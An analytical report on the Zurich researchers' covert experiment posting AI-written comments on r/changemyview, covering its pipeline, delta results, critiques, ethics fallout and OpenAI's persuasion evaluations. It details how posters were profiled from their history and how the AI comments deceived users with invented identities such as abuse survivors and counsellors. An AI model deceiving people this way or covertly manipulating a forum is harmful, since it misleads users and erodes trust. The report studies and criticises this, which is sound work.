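Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview and counted how many earned a delta, which users award to comments that change their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short anonymous draft paper, reports that between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned a delta, depending on the version of the AI, compared with about 3% of human comments.

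The forum's users were unpaid and didn't know that researchers were watching, so they had no reason to give the answers that a researcher would like. But the researchers discarded more than half of the posts, let the models lie about who they were, and compared the AI with humans who had picked their own discussions. The AI comments probably earned deltas more often than typical human comments, but it is uncertain how much more often and how much the lies contributed.

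### How the forum works

The forum opened in January 2013 and had more than 3.8 million subscribers by 2025. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) describes its rules. Users post an opinion they accept may be wrong and explain it in at least 500 characters. Moderators expect them to respond promptly to challengers. Direct replies to the post must question at least one part of the opinion, but replies to other comments may agree with it.

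When a comment changes a poster's mind, the poster replies to it with a delta (Δ) and explains how their view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a public ranking of the users with the most deltas. One post can produce several deltas, and users other than the poster can also award them. In the discussions from 2013 to 2015 that Tan and colleagues collected, most posters gave no deltas, and the rest gave 1.5 on average.

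According to *Change My View?* (2026), a study of older discussions from the forum, a delta can mark a full reversal, a revised position or a mere concession that the other side has a good point. In an example from the Zurich researchers' draft, the poster wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects with staff shortages, and one commenter argued that unequal pay would breed resentment among colleagues. The poster thanked the commenter for pointing out "factors that I previously ignored" and awarded a delta, but it is unclear whether the poster had dropped the proposal.

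### How the researchers produced the comments

The researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three versions of the AI:

- The generic version saw only the title and text of the post.
- The personalized version also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
- The community-aligned version was a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on older comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write like the forum's successful users.

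The generic and personalized versions used a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. All three were already available to the public. Each comment went through six steps:

1. Claude, with access to web search, filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, because the training data of at least one model ended then.
2. Software assigned the post to a version at random, while keeping the three groups similar in topic and readability.
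3. If the post was in the personalized group, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their personal details.
4. The models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. Another model acted as judge in a knockout tournament, comparing candidates in pairs until one was left.
6. A researcher reviewed the winning reply and posted it from one of the project's accounts after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes and never less than 10.

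The results therefore describe the whole procedure, not any one model. The forum's moderators objected to this in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), their 26 April 2025 announcement telling users about the experiment. They argued that using several models for different tasks raises doubts about whether the findings are sound. This design does make it impossible to say which model was most persuasive, but the combined effect is still worth knowing because someone who wanted to manipulate a forum could copy the entire procedure.

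404 Media published the instructions for the profiling step in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers asked the model to act as an expert investigator and look for implicit clues in a person's writing, such as references to college or a first job that would suggest an age, or to a local sports team that would suggest a city. For politics, the model could choose progressive, conservative, centrist or unknown. The researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. They didn't report how often the guesses were right, which would have been hard to check because most Reddit users are anonymous.

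According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025), the team posted 1,783 comments from 34 accounts. Reddit's automated spam filters shadowbanned 21 of these accounts, hiding their comments from other users without telling the account holder. The other 13 were still active when the moderators published their names. By the researchers' count, the comments earned more than 20,000 upvotes and 137 deltas.

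### Invented people

The researchers told the moderators that they had manually reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. They also argued on Reddit that calling the accounts bots was misleading, since a human had approved and posted each comment. But they evidently didn't consider false identities harmful. In February 2025, an account called flippitjiBBer claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape in a discussion about sexual violence against men. Other accounts posed as a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One account accused members of a religious group of causing the deaths of hundreds of innocent people.

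The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* lists more examples from the comments that the moderators made public. An account argued against a ban on paid surrogacy by claiming to have been a surrogate mother, and others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans. One argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, a comment that must also have passed the human review.

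The Decoder's suggestion that the invented identities were part of the personalized version is a guess. The researchers gave that version information about the poster, not a biography for the commenter, and a generic model could invent a past just as easily to sound convincing. The community-aligned version might have learned to do so from its training data, since real people on the forum often support their arguments with personal experience.

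In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) measured how common such claims were. They analysed 1,532 comments by 33 of the accounts, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. A Llama model labelled each comment, and the researchers checked samples of the labels.

| What the comment contained | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| A claim to an identity, such as a profession, ethnicity or past trauma | 42.9% |
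| A reference to the identity of the person it answered, or of a group | 46.1% |
| Authority based on personal experience | 64.7% |
| Authority based on formal credentials | 3.9% |
| A reference to an outside source, such as a law or a report | 74.8% |

The models rarely cited credentials and mostly relied on experience that they couldn't have had, so the most notorious comments were extreme examples of a common practice. The human review apparently accepted this, although a moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that claims such as "I am a black man" were "manifestly untrue".

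The exact percentages deserve some caution. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed the identity labels in only 100 cases, where they found no systematic errors. They also compared the AI comments with human comments from earlier studies instead of human replies to the same posts, and they call the latter comparison a priority for future work. Most human comments in those studies made no claim to authority. This suggests that the AI wrote quite differently from ordinary users, but some of the gap could come from differences in the discussions and in the labelling.

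### What the researchers reported

The researchers measured how often comments earned a delta. The human baseline included only direct replies to posts. They also compared each version of the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. They classed users in that group as experts if they had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval | Higher than this share of regular users | Higher than this share of experts |
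|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | – | – |

The personalized version did almost seven times as well as the human baseline, though it failed more than four times out of five. The comparison with regular users addresses the objection that the 2.7% includes hurried replies from people who rarely visit the forum. However, the researchers selected experts by how many deltas they had earned, not by how often they succeeded, so someone who earned 30 deltas with 3,000 comments would count as an expert despite a success rate of 1%.

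In the draft, the researchers overstate their findings when they write that the personalized version came close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI. They measured how often one comment earned a mark of approval from people who had asked others to change their minds. That is a narrower skill than persuading a hostile audience or keeping someone persuaded for a month. The percentiles for regular users also describe only people who chose to spend time on this forum.

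### Were the human comments a fair comparison?

Random assignment lets the researchers compare the three versions of the AI with each other, but not with humans, because the human commenters chose which posts to answer and when. The researchers could have compared the AI with humans more reliably by recruiting people to answer randomly chosen posts under the same conditions, or by comparing the AI comment with human replies to the same post.

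The filter that removed posts about recent events may have biased the comparison. If posters are harder to persuade about current politics than about, say, films, the AI faced easier cases than the humans did. The draft contains no sign that the researchers removed the same posts from the human baseline. However, they found consistent results across topics, which makes this bias less likely.

Most AI comments also probably arrived soon after the post, while the human baseline includes latecomers. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. But even if replying early had tripled the human success rate, that rate would have been only about 8%, roughly the level of the community-aligned version and half that of the other two. The researchers also report that their results hold after accounting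 for the time between post and comment, although they don't give the numbers.

Their counting method favoured the humans because it credited a human reply with a delta if anyone in the conversation that followed had earned one. Other researchers count more strictly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), for example, counts a delta only if the reply earned it directly, without further exchange. Under that rule, the human baseline would have been below 2.7%. The AI apparently seldom replied again in the same discussion, since Jaidka and Ahmed found 1,532 comments spread over 1,515 discussions.

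### The missing posts

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that someone later deleted. Losing 55% of the sample is a serious problem if deletion is related to persuasion, and it probably is. A poster annoyed by the replies may delete the discussion, and moderators may remove it if the poster does not engage with challengers. Someone who has just awarded a delta has engaged and has less reason to delete the post. The analysed posts were therefore probably more likely than the deleted ones to contain a delta.

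The published rates imply that the 478 surviving posts produced about 70 deltas, or 14.6%. Even if none of the 583 discarded posts would have produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human baseline. If the researchers also discarded deleted posts from the human baseline, the two rates are inflated in similar ways and the original ratio may be about right, but the draft doesn't make clear whether they did.

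The totals that the researchers gave on Reddit, 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, also imply a lower success rate of 7.7%, about half the rate in the draft. The shadowbanned accounts may explain part of the gap, because hidden comments can't persuade anyone. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the publicly reported totals were between 6 and 12 deltas per account. If all 34 accounts had earned at least 6, the total would have exceeded 200, so some must have earned fewer. The 13 accounts that Reddit hadn't hidden could have earned nearly all 137, an average of up to 10.5 each. The 7.7% rate therefore probably understates how persuasive readers found the comments, and 14.6% probably overstates it.

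The totals also include comments that the draft doesn't account for, since the archive alone covers over 450 more discussions than the 1,061 posts in the paper. The researchers were still running the experiment when they wrote the draft. According to the moderators, they had also switched from "values based arguments" to personalized and fine-tuned ones, so some of the extra comments may come from an earlier phase. No journal reviewed the draft, and the researchers decided not to publish it after the experiment became public. Retraction Watch kept a copy when the researchers withdrew access to the original.

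### Did a delta mean a changed mind?

*Change My View?* describes the delta as an idiosyncratic, all-or-nothing signal that almost certainly misses smaller changes of opinion. Deltas can also exaggerate persuasion, because posters award them in public. Posters have promised to be open-minded, everyone in the discussion can see whether they are, and a delta is a gracious way to end an argument. In the survey experiments, people rated their agreement in private, and some researchers asked again a month later, but nobody asked the r/changemyview posters what they believed afterward.

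Deltas awarded out of politeness don't necessarily make the comparison with humans unfair, since human commenters can receive them too. They would if AI comments attracted more of them than human comments did, and there is a reason to suspect this happened. It is uncomfortable to tell someone who has just described being raped that their argument didn't convince you. The flippitjiBBer comment, which 404 Media reproduces in full, agreed with most of what the poster had written and offered a personal story with little argument.

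Some of the AI's lead over human commenters may have come from its false identities. An honest person can describe only their own experience, so a former surrogate mother can draw on hers in a discussion of surrogacy but not in the next one, about veterans. The AI had a suitable life story for every discussion. The experiment didn't separate the effect of these invented stories from that of the AI's arguments. The researchers could have done so by instructing the AI not to claim any personal experience in one group of comments.

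Jaidka and Ahmed couldn't fill this gap. The archive doesn't show which model or version of the AI wrote each comment, and they didn't test whether comments with invented experience earned more deltas. Such a test would be informative but not decisive, because a model may invent experience more often in discussions of personal subjects, where people may also be easier or harder to persuade.

The information in the comments may have mattered more than the invented lives. Three quarters of the comments referred to outside sources, and in the much larger British experiments, facts and evidence made models persuasive. But nobody has published a check of whether the sources in the Reddit comments were real or accurate.

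Jaidka and Ahmed emphasize a third possibility, that the comments exploited mental shortcuts. They found that 43.8% of the comments used vivid cases to suggest that something is common. They also describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, although by their own count it was only the fifth most common of eight types, at 24.4%. Without comparable counts for human comments on the same posts, it's hard to tell whether the AI used such shortcuts more than people do.

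### Were the posters human?

*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, published on the University of Melbourne's Pursuit website, argues that the researchers did not control for bots and trolls and may have tested whether language models can persuade other language models. This would severely undermine the findings if a large share of the posters were bots.

The best available evidence suggests that few comments on r/changemyview were machine-written. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used detection software to search for machine-written text in comments posted between 2022 and 2024 on 51 Reddit forums, including r/changemyview. Discussion forums had the least, with a highest monthly share of 1.28%, in r/politics in September 2023. The paper calls its estimate very conservative because it counted only longer texts that the software rated as at least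 99% likely to be machine-written. The true share could be several times higher, and it may have grown by early 2025.

Bots would have to behave very strangely to explain the result. Even if 5% of the posters were bots, and every one of them gave a delta to the AI and never gave one to a human, the generic version would have persuaded about 12% to 13% of the real people, still more than four times the human baseline.

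The Zurich researchers write in their draft that users never raised concerns about AI during the experiment, which they see as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because users may have kept quiet out of politeness or to obey the forum's rules. In their announcement, the moderators reassured users that they could discuss the fake AI accounts without breaking Rule 3, which suggests that the rules normally discourage such accusations. When researchers asked people directly in the EPFL debates, about three in four recognized GPT-4. Reddit's filters also caught 21 of the 34 accounts, though for looking like spam and not necessarily because the writing seemed artificial.

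### Did knowing the poster help?

The personalized version earned deltas 18.0% of the time and the generic version 16.8%. With about 160 posts per version, that is roughly 29 deltas against 27, though The Decoder reported the results under a heading that gave personalized AI "the highest persuasive power". A rough calculation from the published rates gives an odds ratio of 1.09, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.9. The results are therefore compatible with personalization making the comments less persuasive, having no effect, or increasing the odds by 49%, as in the corrected EPFL study.

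The experiment was far too small to detect a difference of 1.2 percentage points. Detecting one reliably would take about 16,000 posts per version, or roughly ten years of commenting at this experiment's pace. The best estimate is consistent with the very small benefit of personalization in the British experiments. Reading people's posting histories, one of the most invasive parts of the Zurich experiment, produced about two extra deltas.

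Wrong guesses about posters may have cancelled out some of the benefit of personalization. False attributes did harm in the Oxford experiment, and a model that infers someone's politics from 100 Reddit comments will sometimes be wrong. Posters on r/changemyview also have to explain why they hold their opinion, so every version of the AI, including the generic one, already had the reasons it needed to answer. Knowing a poster's age and ethnicity probably adds little to that.

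Fine-tuning on successful comments seems to have made the model less persuasive. The community-aligned version earned about half as many deltas as the generic one (P ≈ 0.04 by a rough calculation). In the British experiments, training a model to imitate the most persuasive conversations had no clear benefit either. But the Reddit versions differed in more than their training. The researchers drew the generic replies from three models and the community-aligned replies from one, so the judge had a less varied set of 16 candidates for the community-aligned version. Deleted posts also weaken the comparison, because posters decided whether to delete after seeing the AI's comment, and some versions may have annoyed them more than others.

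## How the moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The researchers told the moderators of r/changemyview about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. By 29 April, Reddit had banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers had abandoned plans to publish. People continued to argue about whether the researchers should have asked for consent and whether a study of consenting participants could have answered their question.

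### From disclosure to apology

The researchers had always planned to reveal the experiment. According to The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025), they contacted the moderators after it had ended, gave their names and asked to "debrief" the forum, or tell participants what the study had involved. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the importance of the topic justified it. The moderator LucidLeviathan told the magazine that the researchers were "rather surprised" by the negative reaction.

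The moderators asked the researchers to apologize publicly and not to publish. The researchers refused, and the two sides discussed the matter for more than a month. The moderators also complained to the university and asked for disciplinary action, as The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reported.

The university first responded through the ethics committee of its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, which had already investigated and given the principal investigator a formal warning. The university declined to block publication, saying this was outside the committee's purview. In the reply quoted by Retraction Watch, it added that the project "yields important insights", that the risks "(e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal", and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The warning and the defence are compatible if the committee objected to how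 the researchers had behaved and not to what they had done to the users, but the moderators cared mostly about the users.

On Saturday 26 April, the moderators told the forum about the experiment but withheld the researchers' names. On Monday, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". He wrote that neither the moderators nor Reddit had known about it, and that Reddit was contacting the university and the researchers with "formal legal demands". Reddit banned all the accounts used in the experiment and, with the moderators, removed the AI comments, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

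By Tuesday, the university was saying that it would investigate in detail and that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. Perhaps nobody ordered them not to, but for more than a month they had refused to drop publication, and they changed their minds a day after Reddit's legal threat. The university's tone had also changed. Its ethics committee had investigated before calling the risks minimal, so publicity probably explains the change better than new facts do.

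The researchers later offered users a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported. They kept their names secret. One told Giovanni Spitale, a University of Zurich scholar who studies AI-written disinformation, that they were receiving "dozens of death threats".

### Who loses when a study stays unpublished?

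The moderators argued that publishing the study would encourage other researchers to experiment on communities without consent. BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* quotes them calling non-publication "a reasonable consequence" that would give researchers a reason not to. The argument makes sense, since publication is much of what an academic gains from a study.

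But the main results were already public, because the moderators had linked to the draft and news outlets had reported its numbers. Journalists kept repeating them. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, an interview from that summer, opens with the claim that the AI was three to six times more successful than humans. The decision not to publish denied the researchers an article, but it also means that peer reviewers, who might have asked about the deleted posts and the comparison with human commenters, will probably never examine the results. An outside team could have checked the data without giving the researchers an article, but it would have had to use data that the forum's users had never agreed to provide.

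### What the ethics committee advised

The researchers had gone to the ethics committee in April 2024, seven months before they posted the first comment. They described a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in "value-based political discourse". One of its four studies would use chatbots in online forums.

The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. Retraction Watch reported in its follow-up, *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to 'stricter review process'*, that the researchers did not heed these recommendations.

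The researchers might dispute this for the second recommendation, because "as much as possible" lets them argue that a debrief afterwards was all that was possible. They can't make a similar argument about the third. The forum bans bots and undisclosed AI-generated comments, and a moderator told Retraction Watch that the invented identities also broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. Nobody could follow these rules and run a covert experiment with AI comments, so the researchers would have had to give up the design or move it elsewhere if they had taken the advice seriously.

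The researchers could ignore the advice because the committee only makes recommendations. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that these are "not legally binding" and that the researchers themselves are responsible for carrying out and publishing their work. According to The Atlantic, the committee can't reject a study that falls short of its standards.

The researchers described the review differently. According to Ho's Washington Post article, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, they said the committee had approved their approach and had acknowledged that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. Both accounts could be accurate, since a committee can accept that prior consent is impractical and still want researchers to obey a forum's rules. But approval from a committee that can't reject a study is weak evidence that the study is ethical,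 and users who read about the approval probably assumed the committee could have stopped the experiment.

The experiment departed from its original description when the researchers later switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments, and the moderators' complaint criticized "serious gaps" in the ethics review. Profiling strangers from their posting history raises privacy questions that a general argument about values doesn't. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee's guide for applicants, addresses such changes. The committee registers a group application on the condition that no later change turns a "no" on its checklist into a "yes", and it won't register a study after data collection has begun. These rules may be older than the Reddit experiment, and they depend on researchers reporting changes.

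### Was it the university's experiment?

The University of Zurich later said, in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. It said that none of its researchers or students were involved while the experiment ran, so the responsibility lies with the researchers who ran it.

This is difficult to reconcile with the university's earlier actions and statements. It had formally warned the principal investigator, which would be odd if that person no longer worked there. It had also told 404 Media that it couldn't name "the department where the research took place" for privacy reasons, which suggests that a department was involved. Perhaps the warning went to someone other than the researcher who left, or perhaps the committee issued it without checking whether the researcher was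 still employed. Judging from the press coverage, the university hasn't explained this publicly.

If the university's account is right, the researcher could also leave their university job after the committee had reviewed the plan, and carry it out while still citing the review. Neither the committee's advice nor a warning would then have much force.

### When researchers may skip consent

Informed consent means that people agree to take part in a study after learning what it involves and what the risks are. Research ethics allows exceptions. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva and a member of Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, told Horizons what she would check before accepting one:

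- The study carries only the sort of risk that people face in daily life.
- No other scientific method can answer the question.
- The knowledge is worth the loss of consent.
- The researchers inform participants as soon as possible, explain why they didn't ask, and let them withdraw their data.

Research in a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community. Hurst says this rule originally protected rural communities but applies equally to schools, and that the researchers should have treated the moderators like a school's administration.

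The researchers called their study "low-risk". They argued that none of the comments advocated harmful positions and that the accounts Reddit hadn't hidden posted only 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that receives about 7,000. They added that anyone could already use the same models for much worse purposes, such as manipulating an election.

The experiment's posts came to about 0.2% of the comments, which is a good answer to the worry that it flooded the forum but doesn't show how a single comment affected the person who received it. The claim about harmful positions doesn't hold up, because one comment argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The Atlantic found another that described the conspiracy theory that a "controlled demolition" brought down the buildings on 9/11 as having some merit.

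Hurst thinks the invented trauma therapist probably kept the study from qualifying as low-risk, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. That is less obvious on an anonymous forum, where strangers do describe such events and some are presumably lying. But an account that poses as a survivor invites real survivors to confide in it. If one did, discovering that no person was behind the account would be worse than an ordinary disappointment online.

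The experiment also failed to meet the standard that participants should be able to withdraw their data, because the researchers had analysed the results and written a draft by the time the users found out. After the public outcry, the researchers promised to stop using the data, which had a similar effect to withdrawing everyone's data.

The moderators said they would have refused permission for the experiment. But one of them pointed Retraction Watch to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part, and said the moderators were happy to help researchers who contact them first. If the researchers had asked, they could not have run this experiment on this forum, which is presumably why they didn't ask. The possibility of a refusal doesn't justify that choice, because asking permission is pointless if researchers do it only when they expect a yes.

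Hurst admits she might not have predicted that the AI would pose as a therapist or an abuse victim. An ethics committee with binding powers could also have missed this, since it reads the plan, not the finished comments. It would still have prevented the experiment by requiring the moderators' permission, as Hurst would have.

### Harm to people who never talked to the AI

Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, and cited the users' reaction as evidence of harm. That reaction still counts if the disclosure upset users and the comments did not. People this upset to learn what someone did to them probably wouldn't have agreed to it, and dismissing their reaction would imply that any deception is harmless as long as nobody finds out.

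Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum itself. She asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told the Washington Post that he felt violated. He had joined about a year earlier after leaving most other social media, and valued the forum as "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". These are predictions and personal experiences, not measurements of lost trust, but the concern is plausible because the forum asks people to admit publicly that they were wrong, which is harder if the other person might be a program.

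Gilbert and two colleagues also wrote *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. The Coalition defends outside researchers who study technology companies, so it had reason to sympathize with an independent test, but it states that "this experiment was unethical". It says the researchers failed four groups: people who may have been manipulated, the marginalized groups that the AI impersonated, the forum, and other researchers, whose work depends on public trust.

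Impersonation can do harm even when it persuades nobody. An invented Black man who opposes Black Lives Matter gives readers false evidence about what Black people think. Invented testimony also makes real testimony less credible, so the next person who describes an assault on the forum may have to convince readers that they are real.

### Could consenting participants have answered the question?

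The researchers' best argument was that they needed people who didn't know anyone was trying to persuade them. They wrote that earlier experiments took place in "highly artificial environments" and often used paid participants. People who expect an attempt at persuasion may be more guarded, and a malicious actor wouldn't warn them.

Critics replied that other methods existed. Pursuit and the moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models using posts from the same forum and testers it had recruited, without experimenting on unsuspecting users. Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin told The Atlantic that the general finding, that AI is more persuasive than most humans, matched earlier laboratory experiments.

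The researchers were right that none of these methods shows how unsuspecting people react in a real discussion. A recruited tester who rates an argument isn't defending an opinion, and participants in a laboratory study know they are being studied. The critics have a stronger case on whether language models can persuade people at all, because that question could be answered without deceiving anyone.

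Researchers can also get people's consent to be studied without telling them exactly what for. Swissinfo cites Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, psychologists in Ireland, who describe how researchers tell participants that a study of fake news is about news consumption, then reveal the true purpose afterwards. Kalla's 2026 experiment similarly hid eight weeks of persuasion from people who were using a chatbot as part of a study. This approach isn't perfect, because participants still know that researchers are involved, but it avoids experimenting on people who never agreed to be studied.

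Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told the Washington Post that high social value can justify deception, and that consent matters because it respects people's ability to make their own decisions. The social value of this study depended on how well it measured persuasion. Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, called its scientific quality "more than dubious" and told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". This is harsh, but the study's weakest part was the comparison with humans, which produced the headlines, and researchers who deceive people for the sake of realism should at least get a reliable answer. A better design would have strengthened the researchers' case, but the objections about consent would have remained.

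### The Facebook precedent

Several scholars compared the Zurich experiment with a study that caused a similar scandal in 2014. For one week in 2012, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts appeared in some users' News Feeds to see whether this affected what they posted, and found a slight effect. Academics, lawyers and politicians criticized the company for manipulating people's moods without asking them, and Facebook later admitted that it had conducted the study in the wrong way.

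Fiesler told The Atlantic that the Facebook study "pales in comparison" with the Zurich experiment, which "felt a lot more personal". Facebook selected among posts that users' real friends had written, while the Zurich researchers invented people and had them argue with individual users. The Zurich researchers also broke the rules of a forum they didn't run, whereas Facebook experimented on its own service. However, the Facebook study reached many more people, and the company decided on its own what they saw.

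The Coalition worries about how such scandals affect other researchers. It argues that companies used the Facebook study and the Cambridge Analytica affair to justify restricting independent research in the name of users' privacy, while they continued to experiment on users themselves. It also believes that companies are probably running many unethical AI experiments, though its statement gives no examples. It therefore demands that ethics boards, journals and reviewers be especially careful with research on generative AI, and that regulators require transparency about experiments on the public, no matter who runs them. It mentions a Minnesota law on social media manipulation as a model.

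Such a transparency law would have covered the Zurich researchers as well as Facebook, but it would only have helped people find out afterward that someone had experimented on them. Hurst's conditions are meant to prevent the experiment.

### What Reddit changed

A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the researchers' accounts before the disclosure. This fits the researchers' report that Reddit's filters caught those accounts within the first two weeks. The rest kept posting for months. After the scandal, Reddit said it had refined its automated tools to detect similar cases. This was one practical benefit of the experiment, though Reddit could have made the same improvement after a test it had agreed to.

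Reddit announced broader changes on 25 March 2026 in a post by its chief executive, Steve Huffman, titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". The measures were labels for permitted bots, continued removal of spam and harmful bots, human verification for suspicious accounts, and better tools for reporting suspected bots. Reddit already removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to MediaPost. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) links the announcement to the growing number of automated accounts across social media, so the Zurich experiment was at most one reason among several.

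Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that registered automated accounts have carried an "[App]" label on their profiles since 31 March 2026. Reddit asks users to verify that they are human only in "rare" cases, when an account shows signs of automated posting. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that users can do so with Face ID or a passkey, and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Reddit was also considering World ID, a face-scanning system from a company run by Sam Altman, who also heads OpenAI.

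Huffman wrote that Reddit wants to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". According to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), age-verification laws may force Reddit to use more intrusive checks in places such as the UK and Australia.

These measures would probably not have stopped the Zurich experiment. A covert operator has no reason to register for a label, and because a researcher reviewed and posted each comment, a person could have completed a phone-camera check for every account. Such checks can't establish who wrote the text. They should work better against fully automated accounts, and they could make it more laborious to run dozens of accounts by hand. But an AI-written comment that a person pastes in remains hard to detect, so the moderators of a forum like r/changemyview still depend largely on people's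 honesty.

### No public outcome

The university announced its inquiry in April 2025 and doesn't appear to have published any findings. Its ethics committee promised to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments. That would address the moderators' main complaint, but the committee can only make recommendations, so it would still rely on researchers to follow them.

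Reddit doesn't appear to have said what its legal demands were or how they ended, and Lee didn't answer the Washington Post's question about them. The obvious demands would have been to stop publication and end the use of the data. The researchers soon did both, so Reddit may have had little left to pursue. This is a guess, and the public evidence would also fit a private settlement.

Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, could also have investigated. She told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of Reddit users, but that she first had to find out whether the university or individual researchers were responsible. The contents list of her office's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, doesn't mention Reddit. This is only weak evidence that she never opened an investigation, because an unfinished one might not appear there.

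## How the model developers responded

The Zurich researchers used models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the EPFL debates used OpenAI's GPT-4. Neither these companies nor Google appear to have commented publicly on the studies. They have said more about how persuasive their own models are. OpenAI tested its models on posts from r/changemyview while the Zurich experiment was still secret, then dropped persuasion from the list of severe risks it tracks. Google DeepMind added a similar risk to its own list five months later. Neither company has linked its decision to either study.

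### OpenAI's test on r/changemyview

The OpenAI test that the moderators cited as an alternative to the Zurich experiment appears in OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report on the company's o1 model. OpenAI collected existing posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, then had its models write their own replies to the posts. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. From 3,000 such ratings, OpenAI calculated

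percentile = probability that a random AI reply gets a higher rating than a random human reply

GPT-4o, o1 and two related models scored roughly between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI said it would consider a score above the 95th percentile "clear superhuman performance". OpenAI (2025) repeated the test on its o3-mini model in January 2025 and got the same range.

The 64.4% in the EPFL study and OpenAI's 80% to 90% are both probabilities that the AI does better in a random pair, but they aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's evaluators rated someone else's argument, while the EPFL participants reported their own opinions. If the ratings follow bell curves, 80% to 90% means the AI replies were ahead by about 1.2 to 1.8 standard deviations. Even the openly persuasive conversation in Kalla's experiment moved opinions by only 0.36 standard deviations, so people seem to tell good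 arguments from bad ones much more readily than they change their minds.

The 95th percentile may also be out of reach on a five-point scale. If evaluators gave 10% of the human replies a 5, a model that always got a 5 would beat only 90% of them. It would score exactly 95 if OpenAI counted ties as half a win. OpenAI doesn't say how it treated ties or how often human replies got a 5. A score below 95 is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't superhuman.

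It's also unclear which human replies the models were compared with. OpenAI describes collecting "persuasive" replies but also compares its models with a randomly selected human reply. Beating 80% of the replies is impressive if OpenAI used only those that had earned a delta, but much less so if it used ordinary replies, since few of them change anyone's mind.

OpenAI rated both o1 and o3-mini a "Medium" persuasion risk and described their arguments as about as persuasive as human ones. That description is hard to reconcile with a score of 80 to 90, unless OpenAI meant good human writers. It also said that the models don't outperform top human writers.

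Three other tests contributed to the rating. In one, people compared short political messages by different models, and a version of o1 without safety training won 47.1% of the time against GPT-4o. In the other two, the model had to trick GPT-4o into paying money or saying a secret word. A version of o3-mini without safety training got GPT-4o to pay in 79% of conversations, but received only 9% of the available money. These two games are cheap to run, but they measure how easily one model fools another, and the results may not apply to people.

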